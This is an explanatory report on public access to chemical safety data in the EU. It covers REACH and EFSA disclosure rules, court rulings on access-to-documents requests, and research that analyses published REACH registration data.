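The public can read far more of the evidence under EU food law than under REACH. The Transparency Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/1381, has applied since March 2021 and covers applications that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses, such as those for pesticides, food additives and genetically modified crops. Applicants submit the full studies, and EFSA publishes them online without waiting for a request. If the paint additive were a new food additive, a toxicologist could normally download the rat study and look up the three animals.

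Applicants to EFSA can claim confidentiality only for certain kinds of information, such as manufacturing processes, and must show that disclosure could significantly harm their interests. REACH requires only potential harm. EFSA must also publish information it had accepted as confidential if that information forms part of its conclusions about foreseeable effects on health or the environment. The preamble to the 2025 regulation on the common data platform lists this duty among the exceptional grounds for disclosing confidential information. The only such ground it lists for REACH data is ECHA's emergency power under Article 118.

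Food companies and their laboratories must also notify EFSA of studies commissioned for an application. If a company leaves out a notified study without a good reason, its application is invalid, and resubmitting it with the missing study brings a six-month delay. These rules address the problem of companies withholding studies, which publishing full reports cannot solve because readers cannot learn about a withheld study from the report on a different one.

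When a company plans studies to renew an existing approval, EFSA consults the public about them, so outsiders can criticise the design of an animal study before it begins.

Free riding is a greater worry here than under REACH because a competitor can obtain the whole report. Under the regulation, publication does not permit anyone to use a study in breach of the owner's rights, and people who want access must accept this. That protects the owner within the EU, but a regulator elsewhere may not enforce it.

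Another objection is the workload. When the Parliament and Council extended study notification to REACH, they rejected public consultation on planned studies because it would have placed a disproportionate burden on ECHA. They also left out the rule that invalidates an application, arguing that procedures vary too much between chemicals laws and that the rule could create new conditions for market access. These are reasons not to copy the food rules in full, but they do not show that the rules have worked badly for food.

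It is harder to establish how well the disclosure rules have worked. In its *Programming Document 2026-2028* (2026), EFSA planned to complete an external evaluation of the agency in 2026. The most useful evidence would be cases in which an outsider found an error in a published study, or a competitor used a published study to enter a foreign market. Counts of downloads or published dossiers would not reveal such cases.

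Applying EFSA's publication rule to REACH would change little by itself, because ECHA would have only summaries to publish unless the EU also made registrants submit the full reports. With nearly 14,000 dossiers and updates arriving in 2025, ECHA could not redact and publish every study quickly. Requiring the full report only for the study behind each safe level would be more manageable. For the paint additive, this would give outsiders the data on the three rats.

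## Can outsiders obtain through the courts what ECHA does not publish?

If ECHA refuses an access-to-documents request, the requester can challenge the refusal in court. The EU courts have made it hard for agencies to conceal who makes a chemical or what a pesticide's safety studies contain, but they have allowed ECHA to keep precise tonnages secret.

A requester does not have to give a reason. ECHA has 15 working days to answer. If it refuses, the requester has 15 working days to ask it to reconsider, and ECHA then has 15 working days to reply, or up to 30 in exceptional cases. After a second refusal, the requester can complain to the European Ombudsman or bring a case in the General Court. The losing side can appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

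Before releasing a company's document, ECHA must ask the company for its views unless it is already clear whether the document can be released. According to ECHA, after the German registrant complained about its dossier, the Ombudsman indicated that companies should have at least five working days to reply, with allowance for national holidays. A company that still objects can sue to stop the release, and most of the recent cases began that way.

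The General Court can annul ECHA's decision, but it does not hand over the document. ECHA has to decide again, and it may find a better reason to refuse.

### The legal test

Suppose ECHA has obtained the full report of the rat study on the paint additive, and a toxicologist asks for a copy. Four questions determine whether ECHA can refuse on commercial grounds:

1. Would disclosure undermine the company's commercial interests? ECHA normally has to explain how releasing this document could do specific and actual harm. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable, not hypothetical.
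2. Can ECHA presume the harm instead? For some kinds of information it can rely on a general presumption without examining each document. Article 118 creates one for precise tonnages. A requester can rebut it, but needs specific facts to do so.
3. Is there an overriding public interest in disclosure? The requester has to show one, and general arguments about openness or health are not enough.
4. Does the information relate to emissions into the environment? If it does, the Aarhus Regulation presumes an overriding public interest, and ECHA cannot refuse on commercial grounds, however great the harm.

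Article 118 does not mention study reports, so ECHA would have to explain how disclosure would cause harm in this case. It might argue, for example, that a competitor could use the report to register the additive abroad. The toxicologist would then need an unusually strong public-interest argument, unless the additive foreseeably escapes into the environment. The fourth question can decide a case by itself, which is why so much of the litigation has been about the meaning of "emissions".

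### The request about 356 hazardous substances

The main case on registration data is the General Court's *ClientEarth v European Chemicals Agency (ECHA)* (2015). It began with a request from the International Chemical Secretariat (ChemSec), a Swedish non-profit. On 1 December 2010, the day after the first REACH deadline for registering chemicals already on the market, ChemSec asked ECHA for three kinds of information on 356 substances. Of these, 311 could cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm, 17 were persistent and built up in living things, and 28 were of similar concern.

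| What ChemSec requested | ECHA's main reasons for refusing | What the General Court did |
|---|---|---|
| Names and contact details of manufacturers and importers | They could reveal links with customers; ECHA was still reviewing what to publish | Annulled the refusal for names not yet online; gave no ruling on the others |
| Precise tonnages | The law presumes harm; tonnages reveal market shares | Upheld the refusal |
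| Total tonnage bands, if ECHA withheld the precise figures | ECHA had not calculated them | Upheld the refusal |

ChemSec asked ECHA to reconsider in January 2011, and ClientEarth joined the application. ECHA refused again on 4 March, and the two groups sued on 6 May. The General Court ruled on 23 September 2015, nearly five years after the original request. ECHA's table of closed court cases includes linked appeals and lists none for this case.

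### Names

By the time of the judgment, ECHA had published most of the names. On 21 December 2010, the European Commission's legal service had advised publishing them. ECHA sent ChemSec its first refusal the next day, and it is unclear whether the agency had seen the advice. On 3 May 2011, three days before the groups sued, ECHA's executive director decided to publish names. The lawsuit therefore cannot have caused the decision, although the request may have helped prompt it.

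On 23 April 2014, ECHA's website listed 6,611 companies that had registered the substances on ChemSec's list. Another 95 registrants, about 1.4 per cent of the total, had asked to stay anonymous, so names were missing for 55 of the substances. The General Court declined to rule on the 6,611 because the groups had nothing to gain from a ruling on names they could already read. For the other 95, it rejected both of ECHA's reasons for withholding the names.

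ECHA had argued that a manufacturer's name might reveal its customers, and relied on the presumption in Article 118 that such links are sensitive. The judges replied that Article 119 makes names public by default, and that ECHA could not use a general presumption of secrecy to override this more specific rule.

ECHA had also relied on an exception that protects an institution's unfinished decisions. ECHA was still working out its publication policy and said that releasing the names early would cause an extraordinary amount of work and bypass the procedure for confidentiality claims. The judges said that the exception exists to protect decision-making, not to spare an agency work. The names were not information about how ECHA was making its decision, and releasing them would not have stopped it from making one.

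The groups won only a limited victory. The General Court found the reasons ECHA gave in 2011 inadequate, but it did not examine the 95 requests for anonymity or order ECHA to name the companies that made them.

### Tonnages

The groups argued that ECHA had not shown how disclosing the tonnages would harm any of the companies. The General Court held that ECHA did not have to show this, because the presumption in Article 118 covered exactly the information the groups wanted. ECHA also did not need to consult the companies or consider each substance separately. The groups had to produce specific facts to rebut the presumption, and they had not done so.

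The groups argued that disclosure was in the public interest because companies were selling hundreds of thousands of tonnes of highly toxic chemicals, and people who knew the volumes could press for safer alternatives. The judges considered this too general and said the groups had not explained why total tonnage bands would not be enough. The second objection is fair, but the groups could hardly have compared the precise figures with bands that ECHA had not yet published when they sued.

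The groups then argued that tonnage is emissions information because a chemical on the market leaves the company's control and inevitably comes into contact with people and the environment. The judges disagreed, because an emission has to be an actual release, and making or selling a chemical does not in itself release it. Intermediates never reach the environment if companies use them as intended. Other chemicals probably will reach it at some point, but the judges did not think this turned tonnage into information about releases.

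Suppose one company sells 1,000 tonnes of an aerosol propellant a year and another sells 1,000 tonnes of an insulating liquid for sealed electrical equipment. Nearly all the propellant escapes. If 2 per cent of the liquid leaks, that is:

1,000 × 0.02 = 20 tonnes

The same tonnage can therefore result in very different emissions, which supports the judgment as a general rule. The judgment is less convincing for the propellant, since anyone who knows how much the company sold also knows roughly how much went into the air.

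### Why a duty to publish was not enough

ChemSec's third request, for total tonnage bands, failed because ECHA had not decided how to calculate them as of March 2011, although Article 119 required it to publish them. ECHA instead sent ChemSec a table of tonnage bands from individual dossiers, which staff had compiled by hand, and said it could not guarantee that the table was accurate.

The groups argued that ECHA should have had the totals because it was obliged to publish them. The judges answered that the right of access covers only existing documents that the institution holds. The duty to publish is separate, and nobody can enforce it through an access request. The judges did not rule on ClientEarth's argument that Article 119 requires a separate band for each registrant.

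The result is awkward because an agency that has failed to prepare something it must publish can cite that failure to refuse a request for it. But if access requests could force an agency to create new data, a single email about 356 substances could take up months of staff time.

A requester can sometimes avoid the problem by asking for information that ECHA can get from its database with an ordinary search. In *Typke v Commission* (2017), the Court of Justice held that the results of such a search count as an existing document, even if nobody has displayed them in that form before. A list of registrants for one substance would probably qualify, but a total that requires a new method of calculation would not.

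### What counts as an emission?

Most of the law on emissions comes from cases about pesticides, which farmers release into the environment on purpose. Greenpeace's Dutch branch and Pesticide Action Network Europe asked the European Commission for documents on the EU's first approval of glyphosate, a weedkiller. In 2013 the General Court ruled in their favour, holding that the identity and quantity of glyphosate's impurities related to emissions "in a sufficiently direct manner". The law firm Covington (2013) warned that, unless a higher court reversed the judgment, companies should not assume that EU authorities would keep any information about their substances confidential.

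The Court of Justice set the judgment aside on 23 November 2016, but its own definition of emissions information is still generous to requesters. The definition includes the nature, composition, quantity, date and place of a product's actual releases, and of releases that are foreseeable under normal or realistic conditions of use. According to the Food Packaging Forum's *EU court decides on access to information in environmental matters*, the public must also be able to check whether an official assessment of the emissions is correct.

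The Court of Justice also held that a link with emissions, even a direct one, is not enough to bring information under the rule. Otherwise almost any fact about a chemical would qualify, and companies would lose the commercial protection legislators intended.

On the same day, the Court of Justice answered questions from a Dutch court about 84 documents that a bee-protection group had requested from the Dutch pesticide authority. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 128/16* (2016), which covers both rulings, explains that emissions information includes the effects of releasing a pesticide into air, water or soil or onto plants, and that companies cannot use trade secrecy to block its disclosure.

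Neither ruling released any documents by itself. The Dutch court still had to rule on the 84 documents, and the glyphosate case went back to the General Court, which dismissed it in 2018. That court thought the link with actual emissions was too weak, because at the time of a first approval nobody knows which products will contain the substance or how farmers will use them.

### Glyphosate and the right to read studies

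Requesters did better in 2019, when glyphosate was already on the market and the EU was renewing its approval. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgments of the General Court in Cases T-716/14, T-329/17 Tweedale v EFSA* (2019) describes two requests to EFSA. Anthony Tweedale asked for the two key studies behind glyphosate's acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can safely eat every day for life. Four members of the European Parliament, including Heidi Hautala, asked for the methods, results and discussion sections of unpublished cancer studies. EFSA had given them other parts of these studies, including raw data, but without the methods they could not tell how the laboratories had produced the numbers.

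In *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019) and in its judgment on Tweedale's request, the General Court annulled EFSA's refusals to release safety studies on glyphosate. According to European Sources Online's *Anthony C. Tweedale v European Food Safety Agency (EFSA)* (2016), the court reasoned that the public has an interest in knowing what enters the environment and in understanding how it could affect the environment. The studies therefore counted as emissions information, and EFSA could no longer withhold them to protect the companies' commercial interests.

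Disclosing a cancer study goes much further than disclosing the composition of a spray. A company could object that the study has little to do with emissions, because the laboratory animals receive far higher doses than people get from a sprayed field. But regulators rely on such studies when they decide that the emissions are safe, and nobody can check that decision properly without reading them.

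### Do medicine companies get a presumption of secrecy?

In January 2020 the Court of Justice decided two cases about medicines, neither of which involved the emissions rule. After blacking out some details, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) planned to release a clinical study report on Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, and toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs. The manufacturers, PTC Therapeutics and MSD's animal health business, argued that EMA should presume the reports confidential and withhold them in full.

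An Advocate General, who gives the Court an independent opinion before the judges decide, had recommended such a presumption. The judges instead ruled that an agency may sometimes use a general presumption but doesn't have to, and that EMA was entitled to examine the reports and redact only what was sensitive. EMA could release the redacted reports because the companies had not explained specifically enough how the remaining text would harm them.

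The General Court had already ruled in ECHA's favour on similar reasoning in *Deza v ECHA* in 2017. Deza, a Czech manufacturer, tried to stop ECHA from releasing information from the company's application to keep using the plastic softener DEHP. The court dismissed the case, holding that information about a company deserves protection only if its release could seriously harm the company's commercial interests, for example by revealing its strategy, business relations or expertise.

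Under these cases, if the toxicologist requests the rat study, the manufacturer would have to identify the passages whose disclosure could harm it and explain how, even if the additive never escapes into the environment. ECHA could not assume that the whole report is secret just because it was expensive. But the cases still allow an agency to refuse if it can give a specific reason, whereas the emissions rule does not.

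### A pesticide exporter's name

The General Court's *AQ v European Chemicals Agency (ECHA)* (2025) is the most recent judgment on whether ECHA can name a company. AQ makes two weedkiller ingredients, ethalfluralin and trifluralin, only for export because they are not approved in the EU. The Swiss campaign group Public Eye asked ECHA for information from eight export notifications, which companies file under a different law from REACH. AQ objected to the release of its name and address.

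AQ told ECHA in August 2023 that publicity could cause an outcry and damage its reputation. ECHA decided on 14 September to release the details anyway, noting that AQ advertised both substances on its website. AQ then added that competitors would gain insight into its business, and brought a case in November.

The General Court dismissed AQ's case on 24 September 2025. None of the presumptions in Article 118 covers a company's name by itself, and the requested information did not identify AQ's customers. AQ could not explain what further harm ECHA would do by releasing something already on its website. The judges accepted that damage to a company's reputation can be commercial harm, but only if the information itself causes the damage, not what a campaign group might write about it. They also held that a requester's identity and intentions cannot justify a refusal.

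AQ lost some of its arguments because it had made them too late. The judges assessed ECHA's decision on what the agency knew when making it, so they disregarded AQ's later evidence, including evidence that an earlier Public Eye article had affected its financing. AQ said that most Italian companies close in August, but it had received an extension and had not told ECHA at the time that it needed longer to collect evidence.

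Companies have also struggled to delay disclosure while a case is pending. The courts refused AQ an interim order in March 2024 and dismissed its appeal against that refusal in July. ECHA had agreed to wait only until the appeal was decided, so the lawsuit delayed disclosure for about ten months after the original decision, although the judgment took two years.

In late 2025, the president of the General Court similarly refused to suspend the release of export notifications in *DLF Beet Seed ApS and United Beet Seeds v European Chemicals Agency* (2025), because the two seed companies had not shown even a plausible case. He took the same view in two parallel orders on 5 November. Yet in March 2025 the European Ombudsman was investigating ECHA's own repeated refusal to release in full a document on exports of treated seeds from Denmark, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman examines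 ECHA’s refusal to give full access to a document* (2025). It is unclear whether the two disputes concern the same documents.

Export notifications can also reveal quantities. *EU chemical firms plan to export 'toxic' pesticides despite pledge* (Niranjan, 2025) reports that Public Eye and Greenpeace's investigative newsroom used access requests to find that planned exports of banned pesticides had risen from 81,600 tonnes in 2018 to 122,000 in 2024. AQ had agreed to release its expected export volumes. The public can therefore sometimes learn more about the volume of a banned pesticide exported from Europe than about the volume of an ordinary industrial chemical sold there.

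### The other ingredients in a fungicide

In *Arysta Lifescience v European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)* (2025), the General Court applied the emissions rule to co-formulants, the ingredients that help a pesticide dissolve or spread rather than kill the pest. Three members of the European Parliament had asked for the full list of co-formulants in Captan 80 WG, a fungicide used on fruit. EFSA agreed to release it, and the manufacturer sued.

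Arysta argued that the list described only a "representative" product, which it had submitted to show that the active ingredient, captan, could be used safely. A separate national procedure authorises the products that farmers buy. However, Arysta confirmed at the hearing that the two lists of ingredients were technically identical, except that one gave an obsolete registry number for one substance.

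The judges dismissed the case on 18 June 2025. Farmers were already spraying the product, so the list described actual emissions. Under the emissions rule, EFSA therefore did not have to weigh how much the disclosure would harm Arysta.

A case note on the judgment, *Case T-222/23, Arysta Lifescience v. European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)*, describes the extension to co-formulants as new and notes that the position is still uncertain for substances awaiting their first approval. The judges distinguished the case from the 2018 glyphosate ruling because captan was already on the market.

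There is no clear sign of an appeal against the Arysta or AQ judgment, and the normal period for lodging one has passed. Only the Court's register could rule out a pending appeal.

### What can a requester expect now?

A requester has a good chance of getting a registrant's name if the company has not claimed confidentiality, and the name will usually be on ECHA CHEM already. If ECHA has accepted a claim, the requester can argue that the company's connection with the substance is public elsewhere, as it was for AQ. A claim based on fear of bad publicity looks weak after that judgment. The name of a foreign manufacturer behind an only representative would be harder to obtain, particularly if disclosing it would reveal a supply relationship that Article 118 protects.

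Precise tonnages will probably stay secret. A requester would need specific evidence that disclosing the figure is harmless or that the public urgently needs it, and would have to explain why the total tonnage band is not enough. The 2016 definition gives requesters a new argument because it includes the quantity of foreseeable emissions. For an aerosol propellant, a requester could argue that tonnage and emissions are practically the same. ECHA's table of court cases lists no later ruling on this point.

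It may be better to ask for the release estimates in a chemical safety report, which concern emissions directly. Suppose the report on the paint additive estimates that 6 tonnes a year reach soil and water, and that this is 2 per cent of the amount used. A reader could then calculate the tonnage:

6 ÷ 0.02 = 300 tonnes

The manufacturer would object that this reveals its sales. But if the estimates count as emissions information, ECHA could not withhold them for that reason, and the presumption protecting tonnages would protect them much less. The courts have not yet had to resolve this conflict.

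Most requests for full study reports will fail because ECHA does not hold them. If ECHA holds the report of the rat study, a requester who can show that the substance foreseeably enters the environment has a strong argument for disclosure under the glyphosate cases. Showing this should be fairly easy for a detergent ingredient that people wash down the drain, and very difficult for an intermediate that never leaves a sealed reactor.

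The paint additive falls in between. Rain may wash it off outdoor walls, but the manufacturer could argue that it stays in the dried paint. The requester could cite the manufacturer's own dossier as evidence, because the published uses normally include codes for the type of environmental release from each use.

The same argument could apply to a robust study summary that ECHA has not published because it accepted a confidentiality claim. Such a claim protects commercial interests, which the emissions rule overrides when somebody requests access. The General Court left open in 2015 whether Article 119 alone governs the information it covers, so ECHA or the company could still argue that the request should fail.

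## What have researchers found in the published data?

ECHA publishes results for every registered substance, so researchers can compare thousands of chemicals without making an access-to-documents request. Until 2017, they could view the results for only one substance at a time, so anyone who wanted the full set had to copy it from the website.

For *Global Analysis of Publicly Available Safety Data for 9,801 Substances*, Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues (2016) used a program to download the published registration pages and store each study as a separate record. Much of the information was ordinary text, so the team, led from Johns Hopkins University in the US, wrote rules to recognise numbers, dates and standard phrases. By 17 December 2014 it had 816,048 records. The final registration deadline was still more than three years away, so chemicals made in large volumes were over-represented.

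The program could read the hazard classifications of 6,186 substances. The most common hazard was skin allergy, with 1,255 substances (20 per cent). Companies said they had too little data to decide about skin allergy for 7 per cent of substances, and about cancer for 55 per cent (3,373 substances). Only 2,260 substances had enough data for companies to rule out the label "may cause cancer". If a dossier contains no cancer classification, the most likely reason is therefore that nobody has done the studies.

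### Repeated tests on rabbits' eyes

In the Draize test, a laboratory puts a chemical in rabbits' eyes and scores the damage for up to 21 days. *Analysis of Draize Eye Irritation Testing and its Prediction* (Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues, 2016) counted 9,782 Draize studies on 3,420 substances, nearly three for each. Thomas Hartung, the team's leader, called this "a tremendous waste of animals" (quoted in Chemistry World, *Searchable database of 10,000 chemicals could help to create safety profiles*).

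The count exaggerates the waste. In 2,076 of the records the company had used read-across, which means that it relied on a test of a similar chemical and used no new rabbits. Some of the 3,420 substances may have had only read-across records, so the average for the substances that laboratories actually tested is at least:

7,706 ÷ 3,420 = 2.25 records per substance

Some of the remaining records may also describe the same test. ECHA withholds the laboratory and report number, so a program cannot reliably recognise duplicates. The team warned that duplicates could inflate its estimates of animal use. If the 90-day study of the paint additive appeared once as evidence on general toxicity and again as evidence on fertility, a program would count 160 rats instead of 80.

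The number of eye studies per year peaked around 1985, before REACH existed, so REACH did not cause most of the repetition. Companies have changed their methods since the team collected its data. According to *Use of new approach methodologies (NAMs) to meet regulatory requirements*, the use of non-animal tests for eye damage and irritation quadrupled after the EU amended the REACH requirements in 2016 and 2017.

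The repeated tests let the team check how consistent the results were. If one test found severe damage, another test of the same chemical had a 74 per cent chance of finding it too, and a 10 per cent chance of finding no irritation. A finding of no irritation was repeated 94 per cent of the time. The test was least reliable at identifying mild irritants. Of 86 substances with several tests and at least one mild result, 77 also had at least one result of no irritation.

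That last figure probably makes the test look somewhat worse than it is, because a substance with many records has more chances to produce both results. The other figures come from only 491 of the 1,279 retested substances, since the software could not confidently interpret the companies' wording for the rest.

Duplicates would make the test look better. Suppose 70 of 100 pairs of separate tests agree, and the data also contain 30 pairs in which both records describe one test. The apparent agreement is:

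(70 + 30) ÷ 130 = 77 per cent

Read-across could have the opposite effect if it made the software compare results for two different chemicals. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the broad pattern is believable because the scoring is partly subjective and a mild irritant differs only slightly from a harmless substance.

### Who may reuse the data?

Hartung's team wanted to put its database online, but ECHA objected in February 2016. Scientific American's *Legal Tussle Delays Launch of Huge Toxicity Database*, reprinted from Nature, reports that ECHA considered the information on its website proprietary and said chemical companies might own rights in it. Hartung replied that the team had used only public data and that ECHA should not prevent academic research. He agreed not to release the database until ECHA gave permission.

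Hartung also pointed out that ECHA had given data to Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, for read-across. ECHA told Chemistry World that Cefic had received only "carefully-selected parts" of the non-confidential data, and that Hartung's team had never asked to copy the whole collection.

ECHA had a legitimate concern that rivals would use the summaries to register chemicals abroad. The team was also setting up a company to develop a prediction tool, so its interest was partly commercial. But a rival that wanted one summary could already read it on the website. The database mainly helped people who wanted to compare thousands of chemicals, and most of them would have been researchers or regulators.

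In March 2017 ECHA released its own downloadable dataset, covering about 15,000 substances. It included study results but not the full summaries, according to the announcement published by CosmeticOBS. The Food Packaging Forum reported that confidentiality claims had removed a limited amount of data from about 2 per cent of dossiers. Claims therefore account for little of the data that researchers could not download, most of which was missing because of ECHA's general rules.

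The download has since grown to more than 20,000 substances in over four million files, according to Körner and Glüge's *IUCLID-Decoder*, which describes a free program for turning the files into a database. ECHA updates the download once or twice a year but still leaves out text that companies wrote in their own words. It also reserves the right to block programs that copy the website.

For the paint additive, the download would include the dose of 50 milligrams but not the company's explanation of the enlarged livers. A researcher could use the download to count the chemicals that have a 90-day study, but would have to return to the website to judge a company's interpretation of a study.

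An undated version of ECHA's *Terms and Conditions of Use of the REACH Study Results*, which still cites data-protection laws repealed in 2018, permits four uses: research, education, preparing safety data sheets, and classifying chemicals. Users can share the data if the recipient accepts the same terms in writing. They must also get permission from anyone who owns rights in a study, which is difficult when ECHA withholds the sponsor's name. If a user breaks the terms and does not fix the breach within 30 days, ECHA can end the agreement. The user must then destroy all copies, and ECHA can ask for changes to any work based on the data. These terms pose little legal risk to a university team analysing the data for a paper, but a real one to a team that wants to build a public database.

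### How companies grade their own studies

Registrants grade the reliability of each study they submit, normally using the four grades of the Klimisch method. In *Reliability and relevance evaluations of REACH data*, Ingre-Khans, Ågerstrand and colleagues (2019) examined the grades of 349 summaries of repeated-dose studies for the same 60 substances as the group's earlier work on transparency. The table compares these grades with those of 539,675 studies of all kinds in the Johns Hopkins database. The percentages in the Johns Hopkins paper add up to 108, so the ones in the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

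| Grade given by the registrant | Ingre-Khans and colleagues | Luechtefeld and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable without restriction | 31% | 28% |
| Reliable with restrictions | 48% | 56% |
| Not reliable | 10% | 8% |
| Not assignable, usually because details are missing | 11% | 8% |

Companies therefore graded 79 per cent of the repeated-dose studies reliable. The plastic softener DEHP accounted for 85 of the 349 summaries, including 39 of the 75 in the bottom two grades. Without DEHP, the share graded reliable rises to:

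(274 − 46) ÷ (349 − 85) = 86 per cent

Companies have good reason to submit their best studies, so a high share of good grades does not prove that they grade too generously. Ingre-Khans and colleagues were more concerned about how companies justified the grades. Of the 107 studies with the top grade, 97 followed good laboratory practice and 102 followed a standard test guideline. The team thought companies might be treating such studies as reliable by default, without checking details such as whether the laboratory had used enough animals. The companies' written reasons were often too vague to show whether they had checked.

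The method also favours industry studies, because academic scientists rarely follow those standards. Companies graded 187 of the 215 industry reports as reliable (87 per cent), compared with 87 of the 134 published articles (65 per cent). The many journal articles on DEHP probably widen the gap.

In an independent check, researchers re-graded 20 published studies from 15 of the dossiers, using a list of specific questions about design and reporting. The companies had graded 15 of the 20 as reliable, but the researchers accepted only nine as reliable. They lowered nine grades, raised two and left nine unchanged.

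In one of the downgraded studies, a laboratory exposed animals' whole bodies to an airborne substance. The scientists suspected that the animals were also swallowing it when they cleaned their fur, so they repeated the experiment with only the noses exposed. They published both experiments in the same article, but the company included only the first in its dossier, so someone who read only the dossier would not have known that a better experiment existed.

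The result does not mean that 11 of the 20 experiments were bad. The researchers graded six "not assignable" because the articles left out important details. One article omitted the statistical methods, which the researchers later found in the original report, and they would have graded the study reliable with that information. Their rules were also strict, since a study that failed one key criterion could not be graded reliable.

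The check covered only journal articles because the researchers needed the full text. Company reports supplied 103 of the 128 key studies in the 2019 analysis, and nobody outside the companies and the authorities can re-grade those reports in the same way.

Other researchers rely on the companies' grades. *Characterization of medical device constituents* (2025) used REACH dossiers to derive safe exposure levels for chemicals in medical devices, keeping only toxicity studies that registrants had placed in the top two grades. This is a sensible way to filter a large collection, but it carries over any grading mistakes the registrants made. For example, a sound academic study with an undeservedly low grade would not affect the safe exposure level.

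### Chemicals that could reach drinking water

A chemical is most likely to contaminate groundwater if it breaks down slowly and does not stick to soil. The EU now has hazard classes for substances that are persistent, mobile and toxic, and for those that are very persistent and very mobile. Under the criteria in *Impact of the new hazard classes in the CLP regulation* (2025), a substance is persistent if, for example, half of it takes more than 40 days to break down in fresh water, or more than 120 days in soil.

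Scientists measure mobility by how strongly a substance binds to organic carbon in soil. The European Commission proposed to call a substance mobile if its concentration in the organic carbon is less than 1,000 times its concentration in the surrounding water (measured per kilogram and per litre). If 2 per cent of the soil is organic carbon, the limit for the soil as a whole is:

1,000 × 0.02 = 20

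A kilogram of this soil would hold 20 times as much of the substance as a litre of water. Substances that bind less strongly than this count as mobile.

Arp and Hale (2022), in *Assessing the Persistence and Mobility of Organic Substances to Protect Freshwater Resources*, screened the REACH register for persistent and mobile chemicals. They downloaded ECHA's list of 22,400 entries in September 2019 and identified 12,960 different organic structures. Where nobody had measured persistence or mobility directly, they used simpler laboratory tests and computer predictions.

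Missing data prevented assessment of 41 per cent of the substances, and the results for another 23 per cent were ambiguous. Measured half-lives, the most direct evidence of persistence, were available for only 2.2 per cent of the chemicals studied, which included some breakdown products and unregistered pollutants.

The German Environment Agency published the resulting list in *Prioritised PMT/vPvM substances in the REACH registration database* (2023). Arp, Hale and colleagues found that 343 structures met the agency's own criteria and 259 met the Commission's less strict ones. The agency gave highest priority to 172 that companies had registered at more than ten tonnes a year and that no other EU rules covered. Another 421 structures were persistent and mobile, but there was not enough evidence to tell whether they were toxic.

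The 259 structures are only 2 per cent of those screened, but that is a poor estimate of how many such chemicals there are. Arp and Hale reached a clear conclusion for just 36 per cent. If the rest had the same proportion of hazardous ones, the total would be:

259 ÷ 0.36 = about 720

The true number could be higher or lower, because companies do not choose at random which chemicals to test. But the calculation shows how much the result depends on the missing data.

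A German Environment Agency review (2023) of 55 monitoring studies found 639 chemicals in drinking water or its sources. About half were registered under REACH, and 24 per cent of those fell into the new hazard classes, compared with 1.9 per cent of the whole register. The higher share supports the screening method, although laboratories can report only the chemicals they look for, and they tend to look for those they already suspect.

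In a companion report, Arp, Hale and colleagues (2023) selected 79 substances as priorities for action. Water suppliers and authorities were not monitoring 60 per cent of them, in some cases because no laboratory method existed. Fifty-one per cent of the substances could not be removed by either activated carbon or ozone, two common water treatments.

*Uncovering monitoring gaps and novel persistent and mobile substances (PMs) in groundwater* (2026) found pollutants that a search of the register can easily miss. Ten were breakdown products of other chemicals, many never before reported in groundwater. Three were inorganic substances from sources such as fertiliser, fireworks and lithium-ion batteries, and most samples contained at least one of these three. REACH does not require companies to assess whether inorganic substances are persistent, and Arp and Hale had left out the register's 1,002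 substances without carbon.

The screening also left out 6,668 substances for which Arp and Hale could not find a chemical structure. Many registered substances are complex mixtures that have no single structure, but ECHA also removes the structure when a company keeps a substance's name confidential. The total does not separate these two groups. A persistent chemical with a confidential name could therefore be missing from the German list even if its dossier contained all the necessary test results.

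### Animal tests for cosmetic ingredients

The EU bans animal testing for cosmetics, but REACH can still require animal tests on the same ingredients. In 2021 Knight and colleagues used registration dossiers to show that companies had continued to test ingredients on animals even when cosmetics were the only registered use.

ECHA and the European Commission see no contradiction between REACH and the ban on animal testing for cosmetics. *Current EU regulatory requirements for the assessment of chemicals and cosmetic products* explains their joint position that the ban covers tests to show that a product is safe for consumers. REACH also protects factory workers and the environment, so it can require an animal test for those purposes. If the ingredient is used only in cosmetics, the company may not use the result to show that the product is safe for consumers.

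Industry and campaign groups have both challenged decisions by ECHA's Board of Appeal on such ingredients. The distinction makes legal sense, because a worker who handles drums of an ingredient may be exposed to far more of it than someone who uses the finished cream. It is less satisfactory for customers who believe the ban rules out all animal testing.

Published dossiers can show that a test took place after the cosmetics ban, but they are weaker evidence of why it was done. A company may have run it for a regulator outside Europe. ECHA also removes confidential uses without marking the removal, so an ingredient that appears to be used only in cosmetics may have an unpublished industrial use. Anyone counting these tests from the website could therefore include some that the ban was not meant to cover.

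### Can a computer predict the missing results?

The Johns Hopkins team hoped that its data would let computers replace some animal tests. It tried a simple form of machine learning that predicts whether a chemical irritates the eye from the result for the most similar chemical in the database. To measure similarity, the program divides the number of structural features that two chemicals share by the number found in either. If one has 40 features, the other has 38 and they share 34, the similarity is:

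34 ÷ (40 + 38 − 34) = 0.77

With a minimum similarity of 0.7, the program could make predictions for 737 of 929 substances. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for irritants and for harmless substances, was 73 per cent. With a minimum of 0.975, the accuracy rose to 100 per cent, but only 41 substances had a neighbour that close.

The perfect score may be partly circular because companies often use read-across for nearly identical chemicals, so two matching results in the database could come from a single test. ECHA accepts that read-across can work well for skin and eye effects, but told Scientific American that companies often fail to justify it for more complicated effects, such as those of repeated exposure.

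Predictions of this kind need the chemical's structure. *COSMOS next generation* (2021), which describes a public toxicity database, took 74,815 studies of effects on human health from ECHA's download. The download covered 9,641 compounds, but the project had structures for only 7,330 of them. When a chemical's name is confidential, researchers may have its test results but be unable to use them to train a model.

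Even when a substance's name is public, ECHA's download doesn't include its structure in machine-readable form. Researchers have to find the structure in other databases, which sometimes disagree. Arp and Hale used software to compare the number of atoms and the electric charge in each version, and checked the mismatches by hand. For 2,522 loosely defined mixtures, they used 207 representative structures. A prediction that is accurate for a representative structure may be wrong for the mixture the company sells.

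Software can also misread the results themselves. A phrase such as "5 males and females" could mean five animals or ten. *Using REACH for the EU Environmental Footprint* (2019) had to correct even data supplied directly by ECHA before using them to compare chemicals' effects on aquatic life. Small errors may cancel out in an average over thousands of substances, but they matter to anyone looking up a single chemical.

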